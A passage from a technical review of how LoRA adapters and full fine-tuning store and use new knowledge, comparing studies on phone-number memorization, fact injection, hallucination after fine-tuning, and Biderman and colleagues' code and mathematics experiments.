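Jiang and colleagues proposed MoRA, which replaces LoRA's two thin matrices with one square matrix. For a 4096 by 4096 weight matrix, a 256 by 256 square has the same number of entries as LoRA's pair at rank 8, but the update can have a rank of up to 256. MoRA at this size got 87.4% of characters right at step 700 and all of them by step 900. Since the parameter counts were equal, the higher rank probably made learning faster, although the two methods also used different ranges of learning rates.

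The learning rate may also explain part of LoRA's slowness. Jiang and colleagues only tried rates up to 0.0003. When Tan and colleagues raised the rate from 0.0003 to 0.003 on the smaller Qwen2.5 model, the share of the data stored after 4,000 steps rose from 57% to 86%. The test shows that low-rank adapters can be slow to memorize, but not that they run out of capacity.

### Phone numbers and altered facts

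*Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (Back, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of rank and memory so far. It tested ranks from 2 to 1,024 on two models with about 8 billion weights, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, using 1,000 to 20,000 tokens of new material.

Their PhoneBook test uses invented names and phone numbers, written as questions and answers, and an answer counts as correct only if every digit is right. The other test, CounterFact, is an existing collection of false statements that contradict what the model learned in pretraining, such as "Paris is in Italy". Its efficacy score measures only whether the tuned model assigns a higher probability to the new answer than to the old one.

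On both tests, each adapter did well up to a certain amount of material and then got sharply worse. Adapters with higher ranks could handle more material before this happened. Back and colleagues conclude that a LoRA adapter has a finite capacity set mainly by its rank.

They also report that adapters store the most per parameter at around rank 4, and less at higher ranks. For each rank, they found the largest amount of material the adapter could learn to a set standard and divided it by the number of parameters. Tan and colleagues instead found more bits per parameter at higher ranks. The limited range of sizes in the PhoneBook and CounterFact tests probably explains the disagreement. Going from rank 4 to rank 1,024 multiplies the parameters by 256, but the largest set of material was only 20 times the size of the smallest. Measured storage per parameter therefore had to fall at high ranks,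 however much those adapters could have held.

The two studies do agree that adapters work better on feed-forward layers than on attention layers. Back and colleagues found this in every setting they tried with Llama-3.1-8B, though their comparison is a little unfair because, at equal rank, the feed-forward adapter has about twice as many parameters in this model. Tan and colleagues compared adapters of equal size and found the same, with a gap of more than four to one on the smaller Qwen2.5 model. They suggest this is because a feed-forward adapter changes the vector at the current position directly, while an attention adapter acts through averages over earlier positions. In Back and colleagues' tests, adapters also generally worked better in the first half of the layers than in the second.

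### Storage limit or too little training?

The two studies are very hard to reconcile if both measure storage. A PhoneBook entry takes about 28 tokens, so the largest set, at 20,000 tokens, contains about 700 phone numbers. At 33.2 bits each, their digits total about 23,000 bits. A rank-2 adapter on all the layers of Llama-3.1-8B has 5.2 million parameters and, at 2 bits per parameter, should hold more than 10 million bits, about 450 times what that set requires. Yet the low-rank adapters failed well within the tested range.

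Phone numbers might be harder to store than random sequences because the model has to look each one up by name, but a 450-fold difference would still be very surprising. Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies also had to be looked up by name, and the fully trained models in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* stored 2.9 bits per parameter on a random lookup table, though these were whole models rather than adapters.

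The amount of training is a much better explanation. Back and colleagues trained every PhoneBook adapter for 1,500 steps with eight examples per step, 12,000 examples in total. Even if every repetition counted as new, the digits in those examples would add up to only 400,000 bits, less than 4% of what the rank-2 adapter should hold, so the training couldn't have filled it.

Because the number of training steps was fixed, the model trained on each number fewer times as the set grew, from about 330 times in the smallest set to about 17 in the largest. The lower accuracy on larger sets could therefore come entirely from less repetition.

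The planted secrets in Tan and colleagues' experiment suggest that 17 showings are often not enough. An eight-digit code contains 26.4 bits of information, and the adapter had stored 4.5 of them after three showings, 18.9 after twelve and 23.8 after 48. The adapter had plenty of free space throughout. A phone number that is missing a few bits will usually come out with a wrong digit, and PhoneBook then counts the whole number as wrong. The secrets experiment used a much smaller model and its own learning rate, so the comparison is only approximate.

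Rank still matters on this account. Adapters with higher rank did better after the same number of exposures, probably because they learn faster, as in the test with random identifiers. *Memorization for Good* found something similar with GPT-2, using the random-matrix method from the intrinsic dimension experiments. GPT-2 took 1,673 passes to memorize a 3,000-token message with 10,000 trained parameters, but only 184 with 100,000.

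### What longer training achieves

In *How LoRA Remembers?*, Xu, Hong and colleagues (2026) come close to testing this explanation directly. They adapted PhoneBook and trained for far longer, making 300 to 800 passes over the data. They also confined the adapter to the feed-forward part of a single layer.

With ordinary training, a rank-64 adapter on Qwen3-8B reached 100% exact recall on every set tested, the largest of which had about 3,200 phone numbers. The adapter has at most 3.1 million parameters, fewer than a rank-2 adapter spread over the whole model would have. This smaller adapter recalled more than four times as many numbers as Back and colleagues' largest set contained.

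Changing the training objective helped too. Ordinary training minimizes the average error over all tokens, including those the model already gets right. Xu and colleagues point out that once the correct token's probability exceeds one half, a model that always picks the most likely token is certain to pick it. Their method, MemFT, shifts training toward tokens below that threshold. On Llama-3.1-8B at rank 32, it raised average recall from 47.0% to 96.1% with the same number of parameters, so the ordinary adapter evidently had a lot of unused capacity.

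Yet the lowest-rank adapters failed badly, which is the strongest evidence that training time isn't the whole explanation. At rank 1 on Qwen3-8B, adapters trained the ordinary way recalled an average of only 2.3% of the phone numbers across eight sets. Even if all of that success came from the smallest set, which had 100 numbers, the adapter recalled fewer than one in five of them. Those 100 numbers contain about 3,300 bits, while the adapter has at least 8,192 parameters. Xu and colleagues also show that the training loss leveled off, which they take to rule out too little training.

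A shortage of directions could account for this. A rank-1 update to a single matrix can only push its output along one line, and the later, frozen layers would have to distinguish ten digits by their positions on that line. Tan and colleagues' rank-1 adapters changed every layer, which gave them many separate lines. Nobody has tested this explanation on phone numbers. A leveling loss curve is also weak evidence of a true limit, since Tan and colleagues' readings were still rising slowly after 256,000 steps. But a shortage of directions fits the results better than a lack of storage does.

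For adapters that cover all layers, the saturation in Back and colleagues' study most likely reflects the fixed budget of 1,500 steps. Repeating the study with every phone number shown the same number of times would settle this. Their results are still useful to anyone with a similarly small training budget, because a higher rank makes recall more reliable under that constraint.

### Splitting the data among many adapters

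If one adapter fills up, the data can be split across several. Back and colleagues tried this with 64,000 tokens of PhoneBook, or about 2,300 numbers. They trained one rank-32 adapter on the whole set and eight rank-4 adapters on an eighth of it each, so the total number of parameters was the same. For each question, they gave the model the adapter trained on the number it needed. The eight small adapters were highly accurate, while the single large one did poorly. Putting the entire phone book into the prompt also worked badly.

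Back and colleagues take this as evidence that splitting raises the effective capacity of a fixed number of parameters. But the large adapter was far from full by Tan and colleagues' measure, since it has about 84 million parameters on Llama-3.1-8B and the digits of 2,300 phone numbers contain only about 76,000 bits.

The amount of training differed as well. The listed settings specify 1,500 steps for this test too. If each small adapter got that many, the eight together got eight times as much training as the large one. The model would then have seen each number about 42 times in the split version and about five times in the single one. A fair comparison would give the large adapter 12,000 steps.

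Perfect selection is also an optimistic assumption. Back and colleagues ran a test with research papers instead of phone numbers, and chose the adapter by comparing the question with each paper's text. The split system did worse than a single adapter trained on all the papers.

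## Encyclopedia facts and research papers the model did not know

A model only has to repeat a phone number to use it. A fact about the world is more useful if the model can also answer differently worded questions about it and combine it with other facts. Learning the fact also shouldn't damage what the model already knew. Small adapters are good at recall but much less reliable at meeting these other requirements, and much of this is true of full fine-tuning too.

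### Three thousand facts in a rank-1 adapter

Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, measured what an adapter learns and what it damages. They took 21,036 facts from DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia, and used templates to turn each into a question. To find out which facts Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct could already recall, they asked every question ten times, each time after a different set of four worked examples. The model answered 2,732 questions correctly every time, 3,931 some of the time, and none of the other 14,373.

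They then trained adapters on between 1 and 3,000 of the unknown facts. Some training sets also included one or ten paraphrases of the question about each unknown fact, written by a larger Llama model. Others included one or ten known facts per unknown fact. Every adapter had rank 1, covered only the feed-forward layers and was trained for ten passes over its training set.

Afterwards, Pletenev and colleagues asked all 21,036 questions again. A fact moves up if, for example, the model goes from never answering its question correctly to sometimes doing so, and moves down if the reverse happens. They also ran two outside benchmarks: MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people get wrong.

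| Training set | New facts learned | Facts moved up | Facts moved down | MMLU | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | – | – | 67.7% | 38.2% |
| 10 new facts | 100% | 2.1% | 24.5% | 61.5% | 30.5% |
| 500 new facts | 100% | 9.6% | 19.5% | 64.9% | 29.0% |
| 3,000 new facts | 98% | 22.2% | 23.5% | 57.9% | 29.4% |
| 3,000, plus 1 known fact each | 92% | 22.9% | 20.2% | 62.3% | 25.7% |
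| 3,000, plus 10 known facts each | 48% | 16.3% | 14.9% | 55.4% | 26.3% |
| 3,000, plus 10 paraphrases each | 99% | 21.3% | 25.3% | 44.1% | 30.5% |

An adapter of this kind has about 1.8 million parameters. At 2 bits per parameter, it can store more than 1,000 bits for each of 3,000 facts. A name or a place takes far fewer, so it isn't surprising that the adapter learned nearly all the facts. But the test repeated the training questions and accepted any response that contained the right answer, so it measured only recall.

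Pletenev and colleagues conclude that mixing known and new facts works best, but the benefit is modest and uneven. With 3,000 new facts, adding one known fact for each reduced the share of facts that moved down from 23.5% to 20.2%. Adding ten reduced it further, but the adapter learned only 48% of the new facts in its ten training passes. With 500 new facts, adding ten known facts for each slightly increased the share that moved down, from 19.5% to 21.3%. The gains are also overstated because the trained facts stayed in the test set. The 3,000 facts make up 14% of that set and probably account for most of the 22.2% that moved up.

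Paraphrases helped the adapter learn but did not keep its MMLU score from falling, to 44.1% with ten paraphrases per fact. That training set is eleven times as large as the one without paraphrases, and the adapter still made ten passes over it. The drop may therefore be due to the extra training rather than the paraphrases themselves.

### Repeated answers and lost refusals

Training on ten new facts lowered the model's MMLU score more than training on 500 did. All ten fit into one training batch, so the run probably took only about ten steps, each on the same ten facts. Afterwards the model gave 22,804 distinct answers to the test questions, down from 48,136. Its most frequent answer, the French town of Alençon, came up 9,393 times in roughly 210,000 attempts, compared with 661 times for the original model's most frequent answer.

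The model also stopped declining to answer questions. Before training, it declined 3,189 questions (15%) with phrases such as "I couldn't find any information". After training on one new fact it declined 758, and after ten it declined none. This is probably because every training example contains an answer, so the model learns to always produce one.

Some of the movement between categories has little to do with knowledge. Pletenev and colleagues count as a gain a question about which region the snack batata vada comes from. The original model answered India, and the tuned model answered Maharashtra, an Indian state. The original model may already have contained this fact, and tuning may have taught it only to answer such questions with a state. Their losses include a question about where the cinematographer Amir Mokri was born. The model's answer changed from Iran to Tehran, which the scoring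 counts as forgetting even though the new answer is just more specific.

The experiment has no full fine-tuning runs, so it can't show whether a small update caused any of these side effects. It also used a high learning rate of 0.001 throughout. Pletenev and colleagues saw similar damage when they repeated part of the work on a second model, Mistral 7B.

### Hallucination after full fine-tuning

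Full fine-tuning has the same problem. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) trained all of a model's weights on a mixture of known and unknown facts, sorted by a method that Pletenev and colleagues later adapted. The model learned the unknown facts more slowly than the known ones, and as it learned them, it began to give wrong answers about things it had known before. The researchers concluded that fine-tuning mostly teaches a model to make better use of knowledge it already has.

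Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the experiment on newer models and looked for the cause. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 facts it knew and 8,000 it didn't, and tracked its accuracy on other known facts left out of the training set. Accuracy peaked at 93% in the first pass or two, while the model was learning the question-and-answer format, then dropped by about 15 points as it learned the unknown facts. When they trained only on known facts, accuracy ended at 96%, which shows that the drop came from learning new facts rather than from fine-tuning itself.

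They also tried LoRA at several ranks, along with other ways of limiting how far the weights move. All ended between 78% and 84% on the left-out facts, close to the 78% of ordinary full fine-tuning. LoRA therefore neither caused nor prevented the hallucinations. Researchers who find slow learning or new errors with LoRA need to compare it with a full fine-tuning run before attributing them to the adapter.

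Kaplan and colleagues had much more success with self-distillation, which limits changes in the model's predictions instead of its weights. They first trained the model for one pass on known facts and kept a frozen copy. They then trained it on all the facts, penalizing it whenever its predicted probabilities moved away from the copy's. The model kept 91% accuracy on the left-out facts and came within 1.5 points of ordinary training on the new ones.

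When learning one fact damages another, the cause is more likely interference between similar names than a shortage of storage. Kaplan and colleagues tested this by training on invented entities that had either plausible names or random identifiers. After learning that a city called "Bergadena" is in Greece, the model made mistakes about real cities such as Milan, and the damage grew quickly with the number of such facts. With random identifiers there was almost no damage, even after a million new facts. A shortage of storage should have caused damage in both cases. Interference would explain the difference, because the model would represent similar names in similar ways and an update to one would affect the others. Experiments with random strings, like those in the last section, can therefore make adding new knowledge look safer than it is.

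Kaplan and colleagues taught a model the format without the facts by training only its attention layers. The model learned 1% of the unknown facts and kept 93% accuracy on the left-out ones. This fits the earlier evidence that feed-forward layers store more, but attention layers can evidently learn facts when there are few of them and each gets plenty of training. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) used LoRA on attention matrices alone to teach a model 20 invented facts one after another. At the end, the model could still answer 44% of questions that required it to apply the earlier facts.

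### How far the errors spread

In *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (September 2026) built a network of 432,562 facts checked against Wikidata, linking any two that share an entity. They used LoRA to train a model on a false version of a fact, for example that the capital of France is Lyon. Then they retested it on other facts, up to five links away, that it had previously answered correctly.

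Four models with 2 to 31 billion weights now got 36% of those facts wrong overall, ranging from 21% for Gemma-4-31B to 52% for Qwen3.5-9B. The models were more likely to get a fact wrong if its answer was a well-connected entity, such as a large country, than if it was an obscure one. Updating such facts also tended to do more damage elsewhere, though that pattern was clear in only one of the four models.

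I think much of this is general damage, though Zhang and colleagues describe it as errors spreading through connected knowledge. In one set of runs, Qwen3.5-9B got 94% of the facts one link away wrong, and still 75% of those five links away. The network has more than eight links per entity on average, so five links reach a large part of it. Zhang and colleagues also trained models on 100 false facts at once, then asked about facts that shared no entity with any of them. Qwen3.5-9B got about 90% of these wrong, although it had answered all of them correctly before. Gemma-4-31B got 77% wrong with one set of false facts and 9% with another.

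The set-up may partly explain the result. Training a model to contradict something it knows is different from adding something it lacks. The scoring also required an exact match with an accepted answer, so a model could lose points merely for phrasing its answers differently after training. When Pletenev and colleagues trained a model on 100 new, true facts, its MMLU score fell by only 1.4 points.

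Small-scale self-distillation also helped here. Zhang and colleagues penalized changes in the model's predictions on 100 well-connected facts far from the update. On Qwen3.5-9B, this lowered the average error rate from 80% to 68%. The same penalty on randomly chosen facts lowered it to 75%.

Their experiments used only LoRA, so they don't show whether full fine-tuning would have done more harm or less. *When Large Multimodal Models Confront Evolving Knowledge* (2025) compares the two on LLaVA-v1.5, a model that handles both images and text, and neither method was clearly better. After each was used to add new knowledge, LoRA scored higher on five of twelve general tests and full fine-tuning on seven. The largest difference favoured LoRA, which scored 1,234 points against 957 on a broad test of the model's abilities.

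### Fifteen research papers

People who want to teach a model something new usually have documents rather than a list of facts. Back and colleagues tested learning from documents with PaperQA, a set of 450 questions about 15 papers from machine-learning conferences in 2024 and 2025. Some ask for key information, some test understanding of it in context, and others require following the paper's logic. A language model graded each answer out of 10.

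They trained adapters on the original text, or on material that GPT-4.1 had written from it: question-answer pairs, summaries and rewrites.

| Training text | Average tokens | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 947 | 3.19 | 4.59 |
| Question-answer pairs | 1,401 | 5.89 | 5.41 |
| Original text and pairs | 1,841 | 6.30 | 5.37 |
| Summaries and pairs | 2,995 | 6.38 | 5.66 |
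| Rewrites and pairs | 3,004 | 6.65 | 5.43 |
| All four | 4,088 | 6.82 | 5.61 |

The form of the text made a large difference on Llama, where the score rose from 3.19 to 6.82. Question-answer pairs alone accounted for about three quarters of that improvement, with only one and a half times as many tokens as the original text. On Qwen, the whole improvement was about one point.

Some of the benefit may come from practice for the test, since the pairs have the same format as the test questions and some may contain nearly the same questions. The larger training sets may also have meant more training. The quality of the pairs mattered too, since those written by GPT-4.1 worked better than those written by Llama-3.1-8B. Back and colleagues didn't include full fine-tuning in these comparisons, so we can't tell from them whether it would have taught the model more from the original text.

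### Why the form of the training text matters

Suppose a paper reports that a new method scored 81% on some benchmark. A model trained on the paper learns to predict "81%" from the text that precedes that number in the paper. But someone who asks about the result gives only the names of the method and the benchmark, and training on the paper does little to teach the model to recall the number from those names alone. Training on a question-answer pair teaches this directly.

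Training on text also teaches facts in only one direction. A model that learns to complete "the method with the highest score is" with a name has not practiced producing the score from the name. Rewrites and summaries reorder the same information, so each piece sometimes comes before the others and sometimes after. Well-known facts already appear in different orders in pretraining data because thousands of documents mention them, but a new paper provides only one version.

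O'Neill and colleagues tested the effect of wording much more cleanly than PaperQA did. They invented 247 facts, such as "Zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C". They then trained Qwen3 models on each fact either by repeating the statement in two fixed formats or by using 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions with answers, and consequences of the fact.

They then asked five kinds of new questions. Recall and paraphrase questions ask for the fact itself. Application questions require the model to use the fact, for example to explain how to turn solid Zorvathine into a liquid. Composition questions combine it with other knowledge, such as whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. Counterfactual questions ask how Zorvathine differs from an ordinary metal.

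O'Neill and colleagues graded every answer twice. Strict grading required the correct conclusion, while lenient grading also accepted the fact alone. For example, an answer containing the fact that Zorvathine melts below −10 °C, but not the conclusion that the vessel would melt, passes only the lenient test. Lenient scores were 26 to 28 points higher than strict ones after training on repeated statements, but only 3 to 4 points higher after training on varied examples.

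When O'Neill and colleagues extended training on the repeated statement from 24 steps to 192, recall stayed high but the model got no better at using the fact. With the same 192 steps spread over 24 different recall and paraphrase examples, the difference between the scores shrank from 27.4 points to 5.4. This is strong evidence that variety itself helps, because the amount of training was the same and the examples contained no worked applications that could have served as practice for the test.

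Varied examples also helped models retain facts. When O'Neill and colleagues taught a model 20 facts one after another with repeated statements, it could answer only 1% of questions about the earlier facts at the end. With varied examples, it could answer 46%. Using varied examples for the later facts raised accuracy on an earlier fact by about 38 points, while how they had taught the earlier fact surprisingly hardly mattered.

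Much of what looked like forgetting was confusion between facts. Even when a model could no longer answer any question about a fact correctly, it still assigned the original statement a much higher probability than it had before learning the fact, and about 69% of its wrong answers contained something from a later fact. Training on a repeated statement changes the weights more than the same number of steps on varied examples, so some of the benefit of variety may come from smaller updates. Even with varied examples, the model's average on a set of general tests had dropped from 81% to 62% after 20 facts.

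### Answering from memory or from the text

A user can put a document in the prompt instead of training it into the weights. Back and colleagues compared the two methods on NarrativeQA, which asks questions about long stories, and QuALITY, which asks multiple-choice questions about long passages. NarrativeQA scores measure how much an answer's wording overlaps with a reference answer, and QuALITY scores are the percentage of correct choices.

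| Method | NarrativeQA, Llama-3.1-8B | QuALITY, Llama-3.1-8B | NarrativeQA, Qwen3-8B | QuALITY, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no text | 13.1 | 32.0 | 16.4 | 26.1 |
| One adapter, no text | 27.1 | 42.4 | 25.8 | 44.1 |
| Original model, text in prompt | 33.8 | 70.2 | 35.2 | 72.9 |
| One adapter, text in prompt | 35.4 | 64.1 | 32.3 | 67.5 |

The adapter raised Llama's score on NarrativeQA by about two thirds as much as the text did, but on QuALITY by only about a quarter as much. Part of the NarrativeQA gain may come from style, because a model can increase its overlap with the reference answers by learning to answer in the same short form. Style matters less on QuALITY, where the model picks from a set of options, so the larger gap there between the adapter and the text is probably the better guide to how much usable detail the adapter held.

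An adapter is therefore a poor substitute for the text when accuracy matters and the text fits in the prompt. Its main advantage is speed, because the model doesn't have to process the whole document again for every question. On the smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, the adapter did about as well as the text on NarrativeQA and slightly better on QuALITY. But this model scored 26% on QuALITY with the text and 25.8% without it, so it couldn't make use of a long text.

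When the prompt already contained the text, adding one adapter raised Llama's NarrativeQA score slightly and lowered the other three scores. Back and colleagues had better results when they trained a separate adapter on each part of a document and merged the three most relevant ones. With the text also in the prompt, this method scored 38.8 on NarrativeQA with Llama and 76.3 on QuALITY with Qwen, both higher than with the text alone.

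*Understanding Parametric Knowledge Injection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reports a similar pattern on questions that require several facts. Parameters trained on the relevant documents worked poorly on their own but helped when the documents were also in the prompt. The proposed explanation is that the parameters lose fine details, which the documents then supply.

### LoRA and full fine-tuning on the same facts

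Very few experiments train a model on the same new facts with both LoRA and full fine-tuning and test recall separately from inference. O'Neill and colleagues did so with Qwen3-4B. The gap between lenient and strict scores was about the same for both methods, large after repeated statements and small after varied examples. The wording of the training text affected this gap more than the number of trained weights did. But O'Neill and colleagues chose the learning rate for full fine-tuning so that its lenient score after one fact would match LoRA's, so the experiment can't show which method learns the fact better.

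Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) made a more direct comparison in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*. They used biomedical facts, and before this training the models could answer fewer than 5% of the questions about them. For each question, they trained a fresh model with 30 passes over just the few facts needed to answer it.

They tested two kinds of inference. In a chaining question, the model must use one fact to reach the next. For example, a model might learn that the gene IGFBP3 is expressed in embryos and that the drug mecasermin targets IGFBP3, and then be asked which drug targets the genes expressed in embryos. In an intersection question, the model must find what two things have in common, such as the protein that carries two given drugs. Intersection questions are much easier, because that protein was already the answer to both training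 questions.

Both methods reached nearly perfect recall of the facts themselves. The table shows the average number of passes this took for the chaining questions and the final accuracy on both kinds of inference.

| Model | Passes to memorize: LoRA / full | Chaining: LoRA / full | Intersection: LoRA / full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10.9 / 2.1 | 33% / 59% | 89% / 89% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 10.9 / 2.5 | 32% / 61% | 85% / 91% |
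| Llama-3.2-1B | 9.8 / 2.6 | 32% / 30% | 94% / 90% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 10.4 / 2.4 | 30% / 32% | 88% / 92% |

Full fine-tuning was nearly twice as good as LoRA at chaining on the Qwen models, but no better on the Llama models. This is the best evidence so far that LoRA can store a fact in a less usable form, but it's hard to interpret because Dai and colleagues used the same learning rate, 0.00002, for both methods. That is only a fifth of the rate in their larger LoRA experiments, and He and colleagues cite evidence that LoRA is more sensitive to the learning rate than full fine-tuning. That choice probably explains much of LoRA's slow memorization, and it could also explain its weaker chaining on Qwen. Repeating the comparison with the best rate for each method would show whether the difference is real.

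Lack of capacity is a very unlikely explanation, since each adapter had rank 8, covered every layer and had to learn only a handful of facts. Chaining also got harder with more facts. When Dai and colleagues used LoRA to teach 1,000 facts at once, at the higher learning rate, recall stayed close to 100% but chaining accuracy was between 8% and 18% on six models. They didn't run full fine-tuning with this many facts.

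Dai and colleagues' explanation is that the fact is in the wrong layers. A transformer processes its input layer by layer, so to answer a chaining question in one go, it has to find the gene early enough for later layers to look up the drug. If the first fact only becomes available in a late layer, too few layers are left for the second step. Dai and colleagues tested this by copying the model's internal representation of the first entity from one layer into another as it processed the question. With the best pair of layers for each question, this raised chaining accuracy on Qwen2.5-7B from 12% to 50%. Copying in the representation from an unrelated question raised it only to 19%. They found the best pair by checking which ones gave the right answer, so 50% is an upper limit that a user could not achieve.

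Asking the model to reason in two written steps raised accuracy on the same questions to 39%. Once the model has written down the gene, it can use that text to look up the drug. Dai and colleagues also tried to fix the problem during training, by pushing the middle layers to represent the entity the way later layers do, but this raised chaining accuracy on Qwen2.5-3B only from 10% to 19%.

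## Code and mathematics corpora: the 2024 comparison with full fine-tuning

Developers may want a model to learn a whole subject, rather than separate facts, from billions of tokens of text. Biderman and colleagues shaped the debate over whether LoRA can do this by comparing it with full fine-tuning on code and mathematics. LoRA did clearly worse after long training on plain text. It roughly matched full fine-tuning on smaller sets of questions and answers, though for code it needed a very high rank.

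### The model, the data and the tests

The study used Llama-2-7B, a model Meta released in 2023 that is weak by current standards. After full fine-tuning or training with a high-rank adapter, it solved at best about half of the programming problems and 64% of the mathematics problems. According to *LLM-Based FORM Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning* (2026), Qwen3-8B, a newer model of similar size, without fine-tuning solves 63.4% of problems from the same programming test and 92.0% of a 200-problem sample from the same mathematics test. Code and mathematics were much newer to Llama-2-7B than they would be to a model released today.

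For continued pretraining, Biderman and colleagues used up to 20 billion tokens of either Python code from GitHub or mathematical web pages from a collection called OpenWebMath. For instruction tuning, they made up to 16 passes over much smaller sets of programming or mathematics questions with answers.

HumanEval, the programming test, has 164 short problems. The model wrote 50 programs for each problem, and its score is the average share that passed all the supplied checks. GSM8K, the mathematics test, has 1,319 grade-school word problems. To measure forgetting, Biderman and colleagues averaged the model's scores on three tests of common sense and school science, where a lower average means more forgetting.

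The 2024 comparison used adapters of rank 16, 64 and 256 on all the weight matrices in each layer. The rank-256 adapters have about 640 million trainable parameters, almost a tenth as many as the model itself, so the update is small only compared with full fine-tuning.

The 2024 comparison included a search for a good learning rate for each method, and the choice mattered more for LoRA. In two-pass instruction-tuning runs at rank 64, the best rates for LoRA were 10 to 20 times those for full fine-tuning. No other LoRA rate tested reached 90% of the best rate's score, whereas full fine-tuning had two or three acceptable alternatives.

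### Continued pretraining

The table gives the test scores after 4 and 20 billion tokens, and the average on the general tests after 20 billion.

| Method | Code, 4 billion | Code, 20 billion | General tests after code | Mathematics, 4 billion | Mathematics, 20 billion | General tests after mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 16 | 15.4% | 16.2% | 63.5% | 16.5% | 15.8% | 63.7% |
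| LoRA, rank 64 | 15.7% | 19.6% | 62.6% | 16.4% | 16.3% | 62.7% |
| LoRA, rank 256 | 15.9% | 22.4% | 61.7% | 19.3% | 20.2% | 61.6% |
| Full fine-tuning | 21.8% | 26.3% | 54.5% | 22.4% | 29.3% | 61.8% |

In code, the best adapter needed 20 billion tokens to roughly match full fine-tuning's score at 4 billion. In mathematics, no adapter reached the 22.4% that full fine-tuning scored at 4 billion tokens. The rank-256 adapter peaked at 20.3% after 16 billion.

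At rank 16, which many users would choose, the adapter learned very little from either corpus. The original model scored 14.5% on GSM8K. Training on 20 billion tokens of mathematics raised that score by little more than one percentage point with the rank-16 adapter and by almost 15 points with full fine-tuning.

### Instruction tuning

Instruction tuning gave much higher scores with far less data, and LoRA did much better in comparison. These are the results after four passes:

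| Method | Code | General tests after code | Mathematics | General tests after mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 16 | 35.8% | 65.2% | 58.0% | 61.6% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 41.7% | 63.2% | 62.4% | 60.8% |
| LoRA, rank 256 | 49.8% | 63.1% | 62.5% | 59.9% |
| Full fine-tuning | 47.0% | 51.2% | 64.2% | 59.0% |

Full fine-tuning reached its best code score, 49.7%, after eight passes, so rank 256 matched it in half as many passes. In mathematics, rank 256 peaked at 63.4% after eight passes, compared with 64.2% for full fine-tuning after four. Ranks 16 and 64 scored much lower in code, and rank 16 also trailed in mathematics.

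Whether adapters match full fine-tuning in code depends somewhat on how the model generates its programs. The models generated the 50 programs per problem at a low temperature, which keeps a model close to its most likely output. When Biderman and colleagues raised the temperature and generated 256 programs per problem, the fully fine-tuned model did better than every adapter, both on single attempts and on the chance of at least one success in many attempts.

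They also tuned the model on Tülu-v2-mix, a general collection of about 326,000 conversations, problems and other examples. On a conversation test with only 80 questions, all three ranks came within the margin of error of full fine-tuning. Rank 16 did worse on GSM8K, a mathematics test, where it peaked at 28.0%, compared with 33.5% for rank 256 and 32.4% for full fine-tuning.

### How much the settings mattered

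An earlier version of the paper reported much larger gaps. Its best adapter scored 17.5% on HumanEval after continued pretraining and 40.7% after instruction tuning. The revised version raises these figures to 22.4% and 49.8%, while the best results for full fine-tuning did not change. The higher adapter scores eliminate more than half of the original gap in code pretraining and all of the gap in code instruction tuning.

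The main change was probably to α. In the earlier version's code experiments, α was 32 at every rank, so the scaling factor α/r was 2 at rank 16 but only 1/8 at rank 256, which held the largest adapters back. The revised version sets α to twice the rank, so the factor is always 2. It also adds adapters to one feed-forward matrix per layer that the earlier version left out. Biderman and colleagues tested α separately at rank 256, and twice the rank worked best in both experiments.

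The earlier version of the study concluded that rank made only a subtle difference and recommended rank 16. But with the better scaling, raising the rank from 16 to 256 added 14 points in code instruction tuning.

The learning-rate settings may still account for some of the remaining gap. In code pretraining, all the adapters and full fine-tuning used the same learning rate, 0.00001. According to the earlier version, this rate came from a search, and the two methods' best rates differ less in long pretraining. The choice is still surprising, because their best rates differed 10-fold to 20-fold in instruction tuning. The three adapter ranks also shared one learning rate in each pretraining experiment. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* reports that the best rate shifts whenever the adapter's size changes, so a shared rate may have favored one rank over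 another.

A different variant of LoRA probably wouldn't have closed the gap. Lee and colleagues compared nine improved versions with the original on several models, including Llama-2-7B, and all came within 1 to 2% of each other once each had a suitable learning rate. However, they tested instruction tuning and similar tasks, not continued pretraining on billions of tokens.

### The small size of HumanEval

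The gap between rank 256 and full fine-tuning in code pretraining is 3.9 points, or about six of HumanEval's 164 problems. Biderman and colleagues' tables have no error bars, but we can estimate them roughly from the size of the test. A score near 26% on 164 problems has a standard error of up to 3.4 points. If two such scores are independent, the standard error of their difference is up to 4.7 points. It is probably lower here because both models answered the same problems, and a problem that is hard for one tends to be hard for the other. Even so, a gap of six problems is weak evidence that full fine-tuning is better than rank 256 here.

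Running 50 attempts per problem gives a more precise success rate on each one, but there are still only 164 problems, and another set of 164 might favor a different model.

Training runs also vary by chance. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026) repeated LoRA training on code with different seeds and found standard deviations of 0.7 and 1.1 points on HumanEval for two models. This variation adds to the uncertainty, but less than the choice of problems does.

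The rank-16 result is firmer, because its gap of 10.1 points is more than twice the standard error even if the scores are independent. Full fine-tuning also scored higher than every adapter at all eight amounts of data that Biderman and colleagues tested, but these comparisons aren't independent, because they reuse the same problems and the shorter runs branch off from the same long run.

GSM8K has eight times as many problems, so the mathematics results are much more precise. The gap of 9.1 points after 20 billion tokens is over five times its standard error of about 1.7 points, but the difference of 0.8 points between the best scores in mathematics instruction tuning is well within the noise. The clearest evidence in the study that LoRA falls short therefore comes from mathematics pretraining, although the paper and discussions of it tend to treat code as harder for LoRA.

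### Learning less and forgetting less

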